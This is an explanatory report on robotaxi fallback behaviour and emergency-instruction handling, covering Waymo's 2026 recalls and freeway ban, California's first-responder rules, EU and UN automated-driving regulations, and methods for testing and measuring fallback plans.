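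In a later request for information, the US regulator NHTSA divided "passing a school bus" into four behaviours: passing a bus that is preparing to load or unload passengers, one that is doing so, one that is finishing, and any bus with its stop arm extended. This gives Waymo's engineers much less room to disagree with the regulator about which events to report. But a car still has to recognise the early signs that a bus is about to open its doors, and those are harder to define than an extended stop arm.

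"Safe" is equally hard to pin down when one vehicle follows another. If both travel at speed *v*, the driver behind takes *r* seconds to react and brakes at *b*, and the vehicle in front brakes at *f*, the gap should be at least

*v* × *r* + *v*²/(2*b*) − *v*²/(2*f*).

If two vehicles are travelling at 28 m/s and the one behind takes one second to react, it needs a gap of 28 metres to avoid a collision when both brake equally hard. If the vehicle in front brakes at 8 m/s² and the one behind manages only 4 m/s², the gap has to be 77 metres. A legal requirement to keep a "safe distance" doesn't specify which braking rates to assume.

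#### What researchers have managed to formalise

Rizaldi and colleagues translated German overtaking rules into logic and then defined terms such as "safe distance" by position, speed and acceleration. They used a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical proofs, to produce a program that can monitor whether a vehicle complies. Maierhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, did similar work for German motorways, drawing on court decisions as well as statutes, and tested the resulting rules on recorded traffic. Their work suggests that engineers can formalise much of ordinary traffic law, though someone still has to choose the numerical values in the rules.

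Writing traffic laws in a form that a computer can check makes violations easier to find, but engineers still have to make the vehicle comply. In *LawBreaker* (2022), Sun and colleagues did this for Chinese traffic laws and searched for simulated situations in which Baidu's Apollo driving software would break them. They found 14 violations.

Language models can do some of the translation. Manas and colleagues (2024) built *TR2MTL*, a system that prompts a language model to convert a traffic rule into temporal logic step by step. They report high accuracy on a small set of rules they collected themselves, and they intended a person to check the output. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes. However, a formula can be free of logical errors and still contain a limit of 60 seconds where the lawmakers would have wanted 70. Only the lawmakers, or someone with authority to act for them, can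 set that number.

### Instructions for operators and emergency crews

California's emergency provisions now require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* dates these provisions to 1 July 2026. The limit should shorten waits like those on Waymo's hotline during the San Francisco blackout, but a company can answer promptly and still take half an hour to move the car.

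Local officials can also declare a temporary "do not enter" zone. As Sierra Daily News explains, vehicles already inside have to leave, and no others may enter. A company that breaks the restriction may lose some or all of its permission to operate.

Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that manufacturers "must direct their fleets to leave designated areas within two minutes". Alone, this could mean that the company has two minutes to send the order or that the cars have two minutes to leave. The DMV's explanation of its definitions refers to a manufacturer's duty to "issue direction to its fleet", which supports the first reading. A firefighter who assumed the second might expect an empty street after two minutes, when the cars had only just received the order.

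In two minutes, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 1.7 kilometres. A robotaxi more than a kilometre away when officials send their message could therefore enter a zone with a 300-metre radius before the company tells it to stay out. A direct link between the city's emergency system and the cars could shorten the delay, but a false or mistaken message would then affect the whole fleet just as quickly.

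The requirement to leave can conflict with a fallback rule. If the taxi has stopped inside the zone with a broken lidar, the closure requires it to move, but its exit condition requires it to wait for a health check. A car that has just hit someone should also stay where it is. The company and the incident commander need to agree in advance which rule has priority in each case.

#### Manuals and training

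Each company must give emergency services a *first responder interaction plan*. According to Inside Global Tech, the plan must explain how to deal with the vehicle in an emergency or a traffic stop and how to remove it from the road. Manufacturers must also support training. Transport Topics reports that the rules also require a two-way communication link, access to a manual override and annual updates to the plan.

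Yearly updates may be too infrequent. Waymo changed how its cars handle floods, roadworks and hand signals on at least three dates between April and November 2026. If one of those changes affects where a car stops or how it responds to an officer, a firefighter working from last year's plan may expect the wrong behaviour. The company could announce the few changes that affect people at the scene, since sending every small update to every fire station would be impractical.

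The DMV distinguishes cars with a steering wheel, which a person can drive away, from cars without one, which need a remote driver. A crew trained to climb in and take the wheel would lose time on a car that doesn't have one. Crews would find it easier to remember a few actions that worked the same way on every robotaxi, such as contacting the operator or keeping the car stationary, than a separate manual for each company.

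Written instructions are useful only if the equipment works. Manual overrides reportedly failed in San Francisco's 4 July traffic jam, three days after the emergency provisions took effect, and better training could not have fixed those overrides.

### Waymo's November 2026 recalls and the freeway ban

At the scene, the car has to recognise instructions that people give with objects, such as traffic cones, or with gestures that last only a second or two. Waymo's two recalls in November 2026 involved both kinds.

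Waymo had already recalled cars over freeway roadworks in June. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports that the recall covered 3,871 vehicles, after some had travelled at freeway speeds in closed lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

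| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars near Phoenix drive past signs about closed ramps and into roadworks six times |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between lane-closure cones |
| 16 June | Waymo begins updating the software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed freeway lanes eight times |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software again to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
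| 9 November | Three more cars enter lanes closed off with cones |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls covering 4,488 vehicles |

The spring dates come from The Washington Times (2026) and the June date from the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the November recall report on the later events. Potter reports that the DMV acted partly because three cars had entered a closure near Burlingame on 5 November, but the recall report describes three cars entering closed lanes on 9 November. These may be two incidents or two dates for the same one.

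The DMV concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the department noted the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and it paused freeway rides in its other markets too. Waymo has no final remedy for the closed-lane defect, and Rivers reports that it is keeping its cars off freeways for now.

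To end the ban, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The published condition doesn't include a number. The recall report lists 11 closed-lane entries in 40 days, or about 0.28 a day. If entries occur at random, Waymo would need about 109 days of similar freeway driving with no entries to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate had fallen by at least 90 per cent. Waymo still tests on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel, but a small test fleet would take much longer to cover the same distance.

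#### The officer the car could no longer see

The other recall concerned junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo followed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked the officer from view and the car was involved in a collision. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

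An officer's raised hand doesn't show how long a driver has to wait. Human drivers usually assume that "stop" applies until the officer waves them on, even if a bus passes between them. If a car's software checks only whether it can see a stop signal, it will treat the instruction as over as soon as the bus blocks its view. It would be better for the car to stay stationary until it received a signal to go, but it would then need a way to continue if the officer had left, perhaps by asking a remote assistant after a set time.

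As with the school bus defect, the cars could recognise an instruction to stop but set off again too early. Testing whether a car stops for a signal would not reveal either defect unless the test continued until the car moved off.

#### The police traffic break

The day after the Burlingame incident, by Potter's dates, a Waymo tried to pass police running a traffic break on Interstate 280. Hogan explains that in a traffic break, patrol cars with flashing lights zigzag slowly across the lanes so nobody can pass. This gives workers time to remove debris or clear an accident. Rivers reports that the Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

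Human drivers can often work out what an unfamiliar signal is for without knowing the rule. Hogan did not know what a traffic break was when first caught in one after moving to California, but slowed down anyway, because a patrol car was swerving across the road with its lights on and drivers clearly were not supposed to overtake it. A manufacturer could program cars to recognise traffic breaks, but police improvise other signals too.

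Hogan also raises cases in which a car understands the gesture but shouldn't necessarily obey it. The person waving it through a red light may not be a police officer, or a real officer may direct it onto a freeway it isn't allowed to use. The second case could now happen to any driverless Waymo in California.

### How a car signals that it is in fallback

Other people on the road also need to know what the car will do next. Most vehicles in fallback use their hazard lights, which UN Regulation 157 requires during a minimal risk manoeuvre. But a broken-down car, a delivery van outside a shop and a lorry crawling uphill may all use the same lights. A driver behind can see that something is unusual but can't tell whether the car will move in five seconds or wait an hour for a tow truck.

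SAE has recommended turquoise lamps for vehicles that are driving themselves. In 2023, Mercedes-Benz got permission from California and Nevada to use them on cars with its level 3 feature. Police can see from the lamps that the ADS is driving and understand why the person in the driver's seat may be watching a film. The lamps don't show whether the ADS is working normally or has begun a fallback.

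Tandon and colleagues describe a 2022 case in which San Francisco police stopped a driverless car for driving at night without headlights. When the officer walked away, the car moved forward, then stopped again and switched on its hazard lights. It may have been moving to a better place to stop, but the officer had no way to know that and could have been standing in front of it.

A more useful signal would show whether the car might move. A display could read, "Stopped. Will not move until a person releases it." The software would have to enforce this, because a false assurance would be more dangerous than none. The message should also not include a guessed cause, unlike the King Air's announcement, which mistakenly said the pilot was incapacitated.

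Text displayed on the car is useful to approaching drivers only at low speed. A driver travelling at 28 m/s who can read the display from 50 metres away has less than two seconds before reaching the car. On a motorway, lights that drivers can recognise from several hundred metres away would be more useful. A firefighter standing beside the car needs words or a voice connection, and a passenger needs a separate message inside. Tandon and colleagues describe a draft standard, IEEE P3474, for measuring whether people find an automated vehicle's behaviour understandable and predictable. Such a test could show whether a new signal works better than hazard lights before manufacturers have to install it.

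### Testing the argument against the incidents

If the argument is right, most failures should involve unclear rules. The table sorts 11 problems by whether the rule was missing, wrong, unclear, or clear but not carried out.

| Incident | The rule | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise crash, 2023 | Wrong | It let the car move after a collision whose location the software had misjudged |
| Bad-weather stops in Austin, 2024 | Wrong | Cars pulled over where they partly blocked traffic |
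| School buses in Austin, 2025 | Clear, not carried out | Cars passed buses with their signals still on |
| San Francisco blackout, 2025 | Clear, not carried out | Cars waited for overloaded assistants |
| Emergency zone in Austin, March 2026 | Unclear | The company's zone was smaller than the city's |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Wrong | Cars that detected flooding might slow down instead of stopping |
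| Freeway roadworks, April and May 2026 | Wrong, or clear but not carried out | Cars put other hazards first or missed the roadworks |
| Manual overrides, 4 July 2026 | Clear, not carried out | The overrides reportedly failed |
| Closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | Clear, not carried out | Cars failed to recognise and avoid the closures |
| Police traffic break, November 2026 | Unclear | The signal had no fixed form that the car recognised |
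| Hand signals, 2026 | Unclear | The car apparently lost the instruction when it lost sight of the officer |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes the flood case, in which an empty Waymo reached an impassable stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Tandon and colleagues collected the bad-weather stops.

Only three of the 11 cases plainly fall under "unclear", while in four the rule was clear but the vehicle or company failed to carry it out. The sample is too small and too dependent on news coverage to estimate how common each kind of failure is. The sorting also involves judgement, because outsiders can't read the companies' software. That may be why no case plainly falls under "missing". If a car drives past a row of cones, an observer can't tell whether engineers forgot to write a rule or wrote one that the car didn't apply. An incident can also involve more than one problem.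 In the blackout, the rule for crossing dark junctions was clear, but Waymo has described no rule for what a car should do if an assistant takes too long.

#### Perception

Cones across a lane are among the clearest messages on a road, and learner drivers understand them. Yet the November recall report describes cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Rewriting the traffic code would not have fixed that. The argument becomes true almost by definition if every failure to perceive a sign counts as a communication failure, even a car's failure to recognise a cone placed by road workers. It would then not help engineers decide what to fix.

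The hand-signal case is harder to classify. The car had correctly interpreted the officer's signal, so its cameras had worked, at least until something blocked their view. But the car lacked an assumption that people share about how long an instruction lasts.

#### Staffing and hardware

The San Francisco blackout is the strongest evidence that clear rules are not always enough. Waymo's cars had a clear rule for dark signals, and a clearer one would not have shortened the queue for remote assistants.

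Waymo's main remedy was nevertheless a message telling the cars in a region that the power is out. The company had known about the blackout but had no suitable way to tell the fleet. The incident therefore supports the narrower claim that cars need timely facts about their surroundings as well as clear instructions.

Staffing can also affect passengers, who need someone to answer even when they know whom to call. The Washington Times reports that a passenger whose Waymo was in a construction zone said nobody picked up the call for help, though this is one person's account. Clear instructions also can't move a car that has no power. On 4 July, some of Waymo's cars ran out of charge and could not have moved without a tow truck or a charger.

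#### Incentives

In the dispute over Austin's emergency zone, the city and Waymo used different distances. This looks like the clearest communication failure in the table, but it might also have been a disagreement, since a larger exclusion zone means fewer rides and longer detours. If Waymo knew what the city wanted and chose a smaller zone, explaining the rule again would not have helped. Nobody has published the messages between them, so it's impossible to tell.

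California's new rules would help in either case. They let officials define the area, which settles any misunderstanding, and a company that doesn't comply risks its permit. Inside Global Tech reports that since July 2026, police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" for a suspected traffic violation, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. The notice also gives the company a record of a failure that its software may have logged as normal driving.

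The school bus cases suggest that pressure isn't always enough either. The law was clear, and Waymo faced complaints from the school district, a federal investigation and a recall. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened a further inquiry in November 2026 because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it had deployed its fix.

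## Checking a fallback plan against the law and the evidence

The school bus violations continued after Waymo's fix, so a regulator needs more than a company's assurance that a rule works. Anyone reviewing a fallback plan has to work out what the law requires and what evidence would show that the vehicles comply.

### What EU law requires

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles that work within a set area or along a set route, and of cars that park themselves. Its Annex II requires a minimal risk manoeuvre when the ADS reaches the boundary of its operational design domain (ODD) or a failure prevents it from driving. After a crash, the ADS must aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition. Passengers must also be able to request the manoeuvre.

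A fault that doesn't significantly compromise the ADS requires only a safe response. The driverless taxi's failed forward lidar may or may not be such a fault. If the manufacturer can show that the cameras and radar are enough for the whole driving task, the taxi may keep driving, perhaps more slowly. Otherwise it has to stop. Annex II requires the ADS to evaluate its own ability to drive but gives no threshold, so an inspector has to examine how the manufacturer chose one.

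During the manoeuvre, the ADS must aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², unless there is a severe failure, and stop in the "safest possible place" given the traffic and the road. An inspector can read the braking rate from a log, but the stopping place is harder to judge. Suppose the taxi brakes gently and stops in its lane 200 metres before a lay-by. Whether it complied depends on whether it could have safely reached the lay-by with a broken lidar, which the inspector can't determine from the log alone.

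The vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after its self-checks or an operator have confirmed the cause has gone. But the regulation also lets an operator ask a stopped vehicle to creep to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h "with the remaining performance", which implies the fault may still be there. The regulation doesn't explain how the two provisions fit together. The creep may count as part of the fallback rather than a departure from it. A manufacturer should settle this with the approval authority beforehand, since a car at 6 km/h takes a minute to cover 100 metres.

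The European Commission does not allow a remote operator to drive the vehicle, so the ADS has to do the creep itself. This rule is stricter than Kröger and Brettin's account, in which the operator may take control. A person standing within 10 metres may move the vehicle with a handheld control, also at no more than 6 km/h.

#### The 2026 amendment

EU rules have so far limited driverless vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type each year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), in force since March, prepares for lifting that limit, but only for automated valet parking. It adds technical requirements for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h.

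The requirements for automated parking are more specific about false alarms than the rules for robotaxis. A parking car must go directly to a minimal risk condition if it detects that it is damaged or being misused. It may continue at once if a brief positioning error only makes it appear to have left its ODD. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the tests.

### The new UN rules

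In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving systems. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) is for members of a separate agreement, including the United States. These members turn global rules into national law through their own procedures.

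UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month. But the objection period for Regulation 185 runs until the end of January 2027, according to the United Nations treaty notice, so the regulation cannot enter into force before then. GTR 26 became a formal global text with the vote, but it binds manufacturers only in countries that adopt it.

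The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said in March that both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and monitoring after sale than on pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Many of the driving requirements are general. For example, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes a requirement that the ADS's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision".

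*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the software supplier AUTOCRYPT, explains that a feature with a fallback user (ADSF-1) must check that the user is ready before handing over control. If the user doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition, the UN's term for a minimal risk condition. The drafters had planned to explain how fallbacks might differ for features without such a user (ADSF-2). According to GlobalAutoRegs, they dropped the passage in April because they had not fully explored the differences.

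#### What manufacturers have to report

Manufacturers must report cases in which the ADS fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. In April 2026, SAE pointed out two limits to this duty, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Manufacturers don't have to report a vehicle that reaches the condition in an "unsafe stop location", a term the regulation doesn't define. They also don't have to report conflicts with other vehicles during the manoeuvre.

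Suppose three cars have the same fault. The first never manages to stop and runs into a barrier. The second comes to a controlled stop on a railway crossing, and the third reaches the shoulder after forcing a motorcyclist to swerve. Only the first has failed to reach a mitigated risk condition. Unless the other two cases meet another reporting criterion, a fleet could regularly stop on railway crossings without having to report it to the regulator.

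The draft of GTR 26 that went out for public comment in the United States in January 2026 was stricter about crashes than the EU's rules. It required a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directed it to move, which would have ruled out the pull-over in which the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The EU rules might have allowed it, because they require the ADS to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre after a crash, and pulling over can be one.

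### The position in the United States

According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), after the vote each member of the agreement is expected to start a national process for adopting some or all of the text. A country that cannot do so must notify the UN forum in writing and explain why.

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, without prior government approval. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the industry's main trade group, supported GTR 26 but warned that parts of it don't suit this system. US law requires federal safety standards to be objective and measurable, so that a manufacturer can determine whether a vehicle complies. The Alliance objects that the GTR's general benchmark, "a competent and careful human driver", has no agreed measure. It also objects that the rule about staying put after a crash seems to assume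 an officer will soon arrive, when response times vary widely across the country.

That objection has some merit on an empty rural road, where a car could wait in a live traffic lane for an hour. But it supports letting a remote assistant release the car after checking for injured people, rather than letting the car decide alone.

The federal government is revising its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA opened a public docket on 31 July 2026 and will take comments for a year. Several of the 15 proposed chapters would cover parts of fallback, including remote assistance, work zones, emergency responders and behaviour after a crash, though none is named after it. Until the guidance is revised, conditions in state permits, such as California's, have more practical effect on where a robotaxi may stop.

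### The dispute over where a car may stop

The UN rules specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not where. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the possible end states in draft guidance are stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. A car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway and one that parks in a service area could therefore both have reached the required state.

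The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants a minimum standard that a stop must meet to count as a minimal risk condition. Without one, a manufacturer can describe almost any stationary car as a successful fallback.

Regulators have good reasons to leave manufacturers some discretion. The best stopping place depends on what has failed, the traffic and the vehicle. A flat ban on stopping in lane could force a car with failing steering to change lanes, and a lay-by that suits a taxi may be too short for a lorry. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants regulators to define safety objectives and let companies choose how to meet them. AAMVA (2026), the association of American motor vehicle administrators, also prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones.

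These arguments are strong against a rule that dictates the manoeuvre but weaker against a floor. A floor could let a car stop on a railway crossing if it can't move any further, but the manufacturer would have to record the stop as a failed fallback and report it. The Alliance's own demand for objective terms also supports a list of unacceptable places, because an inspector can check whether a car stopped on a railway crossing more easily than whether it stopped somewhere "safe".

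China's mandatory standard, published on 30 July 2026, requires level 3 vehicles to be able to change lanes during the fallback manoeuvre, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The standard specifies this ability rather than a stopping place, and it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. A car that can change lanes has more places to stop, but it may not choose a good one.

The UN guidance had not settled the matter by the end of November 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) reports that the drafters sent the guidance to the forum's November session as an informal paper, with possible adoption in March 2027. GlobalAutoRegs describes an earlier draft as introducing no new obligations, so even if the guidance is adopted, setting a minimum requirement would take an amendment to the rules themselves.

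Britain has put the question on the agenda for such amendments. One of its papers for an October meeting lists open questions about how to define a mitigated risk condition, how to assess its risk and what the manufacturer must do afterwards. Another, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, identifies requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching provision for assessing them. Such a requirement may be binding, but inspectors could check it in different ways or not at all.

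### Testing the plan

The UN rules combine simulation, track tests and road tests with a safety case and monitoring in service. A thorough audit of a fallback plan would add drills in which the data link fails or the staff cannot keep up. Each kind of evidence misses different problems, so a good result from one kind can't make up for the absence of another.

#### Hazard analysis

Engineers begin on paper by asking what would happen if the vehicle skipped a step of the fallback, did it at the wrong moment or stopped halfway. They do this for every step. For the taxi's move to the shoulder, the cases include crossing into an occupied lane, starting too late to reach the refuge and losing power between two lanes. They then trace each case back to its possible causes.

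The analysis can also expose weak backups. Suppose that each of two steering controllers has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing during a fallback. If the failures are independent, both fail once in a million fallbacks. But if 1 per cent of failures come from something they share, such as a power cable, the chance becomes roughly

0.01 × 1/1,000 + 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1 in 90,000,

about 11 times as high.

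A sound analysis shows that engineers have designed a response to each hazard on their list, but not that the list is complete. Cruise's staff had dismissed the idea of tracking a pedestrian through a crash as unrealistic, so an auditor who checked only the hazards they had accepted would have missed the gap. An auditor should therefore also ask to see the rejected hazards and the reasons for rejecting them.

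#### Injected faults

In a *fault injection* test, engineers deliberately break or corrupt part of a running system. They might cut the lidar's power, freeze a camera image or delay the messages between two computers. The test covers a contingency rule's trigger and the detection of that trigger, as well as the response.

Subtle faults are more informative than complete failures. If the taxi's lidar is out of alignment by one degree, an object 100 metres ahead appears about 1.7 metres to one side, which is half a lane's width. The data still looks normal, so the ADS has to detect the fault by comparing the lidar with its cameras. Engineers should also inject faults too small to require the manoeuvre. If the rule tolerates half a second without data, a gap of 0.4 seconds should not start the manoeuvre, but a gap of 0.6 seconds should.

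Passing a fault-injection test shows that the vehicle detects the injected fault and responds in time under the test conditions. It provides little evidence about faults that nobody injected, and no evidence about a misreading like Cruise's, in which every component worked.

#### Track tests and simulation

On a track, engineers can measure how a real vehicle brakes and steers with damaged equipment, using soft dummies in place of people. The physical results are reliable, but each run takes time and the surroundings are simple. A simulator can run thousands of variations overnight, with different traffic, weather and fault times, but its results depend on how accurately it models those conditions.

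Engineers compare the simulator's predictions with tests of the real car. If the simulator predicts that a car will stop from 30 m/s in 112.5 metres and the real car takes 125, the real braking rate is 3.6 m/s² instead of the simulated 4 m/s². The simulator has therefore overestimated braking in every run that depended on the brakes.

A clean test record also can't show that a vehicle never fails, only that failures are probably rare. If a vehicle passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. The rate could still be as high as one in 100 after 300 successful stops, or one in 1,000 after 3,000. This limit applies only to situations like those in the tests, and thousands of nearly identical simulated runs don't count as independent tests.

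The UN rules require manufacturers to show that their simulators are credible. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation calls these requirements extremely prescriptive because they cover even the qualifications of individual staff. It also complains that the text doesn't define how much testing is enough, which is the more serious complaint for fallback rules. A manufacturer could simulate a million stops on the shoulder and still not know whether an approval authority would accept them, or whether they included enough blocked shoulders.

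#### Link-loss drills

To test the fallback plan, a team cuts the vehicle's data link and checks how the vehicle responds. When the team cuts the link matters more than how many times it repeats the test. It should cut the link in the middle of a junction, halfway through roadworks, and while the car is creeping to a better place after stopping. The team should also test a weak link that drops out every few seconds, since a car that restarts its timer whenever the signal returns might never begin its fallback.

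Tests should also cover old messages. If an assistant approves a path but the reply arrives 20 seconds late, a cyclist may have entered the path by then. A car should reject an approval that is too old, even if the link is working again.

Passing the test shows that the vehicle can come to a stop by itself from the places where the team cut the link. The test doesn't cover a working link that nobody answers, which was the main problem in the San Francisco blackout. The British paper on remote support, described by GlobalAutoRegs, suggests possible new UN requirements for how an ADS should behave when the support it expects doesn't come, which would cover both a cut link and an unanswered one.

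#### Fleet-wide overload drills

An overload drill tests the staff, the software that assigns requests, and how the cars behave while they wait. A company can send computer-generated requests to off-duty assistants, so it doesn't have to stop any real cars.

The drill has to be full-sized. In the invented fleet described earlier, 12 assistants can serve about 130 cars during a blackout. A drill with 100 cars would pass easily, but with 800 cars the same staff would leave about 680 stopped. Scaling up the results of a small drill would not reveal this, because a queue builds up only once requests exceed the staff's capacity.

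Drill organisers should also call the first-responder hotline while the assistants are busy, and request a dozen tow trucks at once. In a real emergency, the same few people may have to handle remote assistance, hotline calls and towing.

A company that passes a drill has shown that its staff and software can handle the number and kind of requests in that drill. People who know about a drill in advance are rested and at their desks, so an unannounced drill on a Saturday evening is better evidence. No drill can cover a surge whose cause the planners haven't thought of.

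#### The safety case

A *safety case* is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe. Its top claim might be that the taxi's fallback doesn't create an unreasonable risk. Narrower claims support it, for instance that the taxi detects a dead lidar within half a second and that a field crew reaches a stopped car within 20 minutes. Each claim needs evidence, such as fault injection results or dispatch records, and a list of its assumptions.

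The assumptions are a good place to start a review. In the earlier comparison with stopping in lane, driving on to a refuge became much easier to justify as the wait for the crew grew. A safety case that justifies stopping in lane by assuming a 20-minute wait is therefore wrong on evenings when traffic delays the crew beyond that.

Under EU law, the manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, taking into account available accident data and the performance of careful human drivers. A company can therefore fit the criteria to its vehicle, but it can also make them easy to meet, so the reviewer has to judge the criteria as well as the evidence.

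A convincing safety case shows that its argument is coherent and that reviewers found no serious gap in it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that regulating a company's processes doesn't establish a minimum level of safety, because the result depends on the judgement of the people involved. This is a fair criticism of relying on a safety case alone, but a less convincing reason to do without one, since a list of passed tests doesn't show why those tests were the right ones.

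#### Monitoring in service

Once the vehicles are on the road, the company can compare its assumptions with what happens. Some events, such as crashes, are too rare to give an early warning, so analysts also track precursors. A European Commission paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs reports tests of such indicators on recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, analysts could use the distance to the vehicle ahead to identify the crash as the more dangerous about 88 per cent of the time, and time to collision about 83 per cent of the time.

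A fleet operator could apply the same idea to fallbacks by recording how close the vehicle behind came during each manoeuvre. These records would reveal the conflicts that, as SAE noted, manufacturers don't have to report.

Results in service are the only evidence from real traffic, but they cover only the conditions the fleet has driven in. A company can have excellent results for a year without its vehicles ever encountering a city-wide blackout. Its logs can also omit cases where a fallback should have started but didn't. Each software update weakens the older evidence too, because some of it no longer applies to the updated vehicle.

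### Planning for earthquakes and blackouts

After the December 2025 blackout, Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. The emergency plans that Smith and Wansley proposed would also need to cover earthquakes.

An earthquake would be harder to handle than the blackout. It could cut the power and the mobile network at once, so a company could not send its cars a message marking the region as blacked out. Roads on the map might be blocked or broken. Fire engines would need the streets most just as the cars lost contact, and the people who retrieve stopped cars might be unable to get to work.

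The cars would therefore need a rule that works without any message. A car might leave the main roads and park when it detects several signs together, such as shaking, a lost link and a row of dark traffic lights. Each sign alone is too common to justify this. The cars also need somewhere to park. If each takes up 6 metres, 3,000 cars need 18 kilometres of free kerb, and without a plan many would head for the same spaces.

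A city can check parts of such a plan before an emergency. Officials can compare the proposed parking places with evacuation routes and fire station exits. They can ask how long a parked car's battery will last and who may move the car if the company doesn't answer. A joint exercise with the fire service could test whether crews can release and move a dozen cars without calling the company. These checks don't show how the cars would behave on damaged streets, which engineers can only simulate.

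### Measuring how much road stopped cars block

Suppose a fleet of 3,000 cars drives 150 km per car each day and has one stop in a live lane per 50,000 km. The fleet covers 450,000 km a day, which gives

450,000 / 50,000 = 9 stops a day.

If a fleet's vehicles block a lane nine times a day and each stop lasts 12 minutes, the total is 108 minutes a day. These figures are invented, but a city could calculate the real total if companies published how often their vehicles stop and for how long.

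The rate per kilometre is the best figure for comparing two companies' software, but the daily total matters more to the city. If the fleet doubles and the software stays the same, the rate doesn't change, while the time that cars block lanes doubles to 216 minutes a day.

Clearance time has a larger effect than the total suggests. Suppose a stopped car completely blocks a one-lane road for *T* hours. If *q* vehicles arrive each hour and *s* can leave each hour once the road is clear, the combined delay in vehicle-hours is

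*q* × *s* × *T*² / (2 × (*s* − *q*)).

Total delay grows with the square of the time a stop blocks the road, because a longer stop holds up more vehicles and holds each of them up for longer. If 600 vehicles arrive per hour and 1,800 per hour can leave once the road clears, the same 108 blocked minutes can cause very different total delays, depending on how they are divided among stops.

| Stops a day | Minutes per stop | Total minutes blocked | Delay to other drivers |
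|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 2 | 108 | 27 vehicle-hours |
| 9 | 12 | 108 | 162 vehicle-hours |
| 1 | 108 | 108 | 1,458 vehicle-hours |

In practice, many drivers would turn round before waiting 108 minutes, so the last figure is too high, but the order would be the same.

Location can matter even more. During a 12-minute stop, about 300 vehicles approach in a motorway lane that carries 1,500 an hour, compared with 12 on a street that carries 60. A two-minute stop outside a fire station may do more harm than an hour-long stop in a cul-de-sac. Nine stops spread across a city also cause different problems from nine at one junction.

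A company that reports only one measure of its stops can appear to improve while its performance gets worse. If a fleet with nine stops averaging 12 minutes adds 27 one-minute stops, its average clearance time falls to 3.75 minutes, but the total blockage rises from 108 minutes to 135. If a company reports only the number of stops, it has no reason to send tow trucks quickly. Companies should therefore report the frequency, location and clearance time of stops together, preferably with a separate entry for each stop. Even then, a regulator should read these figures alongside crashes and near misses during fallbacks, because a fleet could reduce its lane stops by driving further with broken sensors.

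An annual average also can't prepare a city for the worst days. At the invented rate, the 829 Waymo cars that drove through the blackout area would have had two or three lane stops in total in a day. They actually made 1,593 long stops in 11 hours, though not all of those were in live lanes.

EU law already requires most of the data. Annex II requires the ADS to record when it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre and when it reaches a minimal risk condition, with the reason, the GPS position and the time to within a second. GPS can be wrong by several metres, which is enough to confuse a traffic lane with the shoulder, so the record also needs a camera image or the ADS's own estimate of which lane it is in. The list of events has no entry for when the vehicle leaves or is towed, so a city can count the stops but can't calculate how long they blocked the road.
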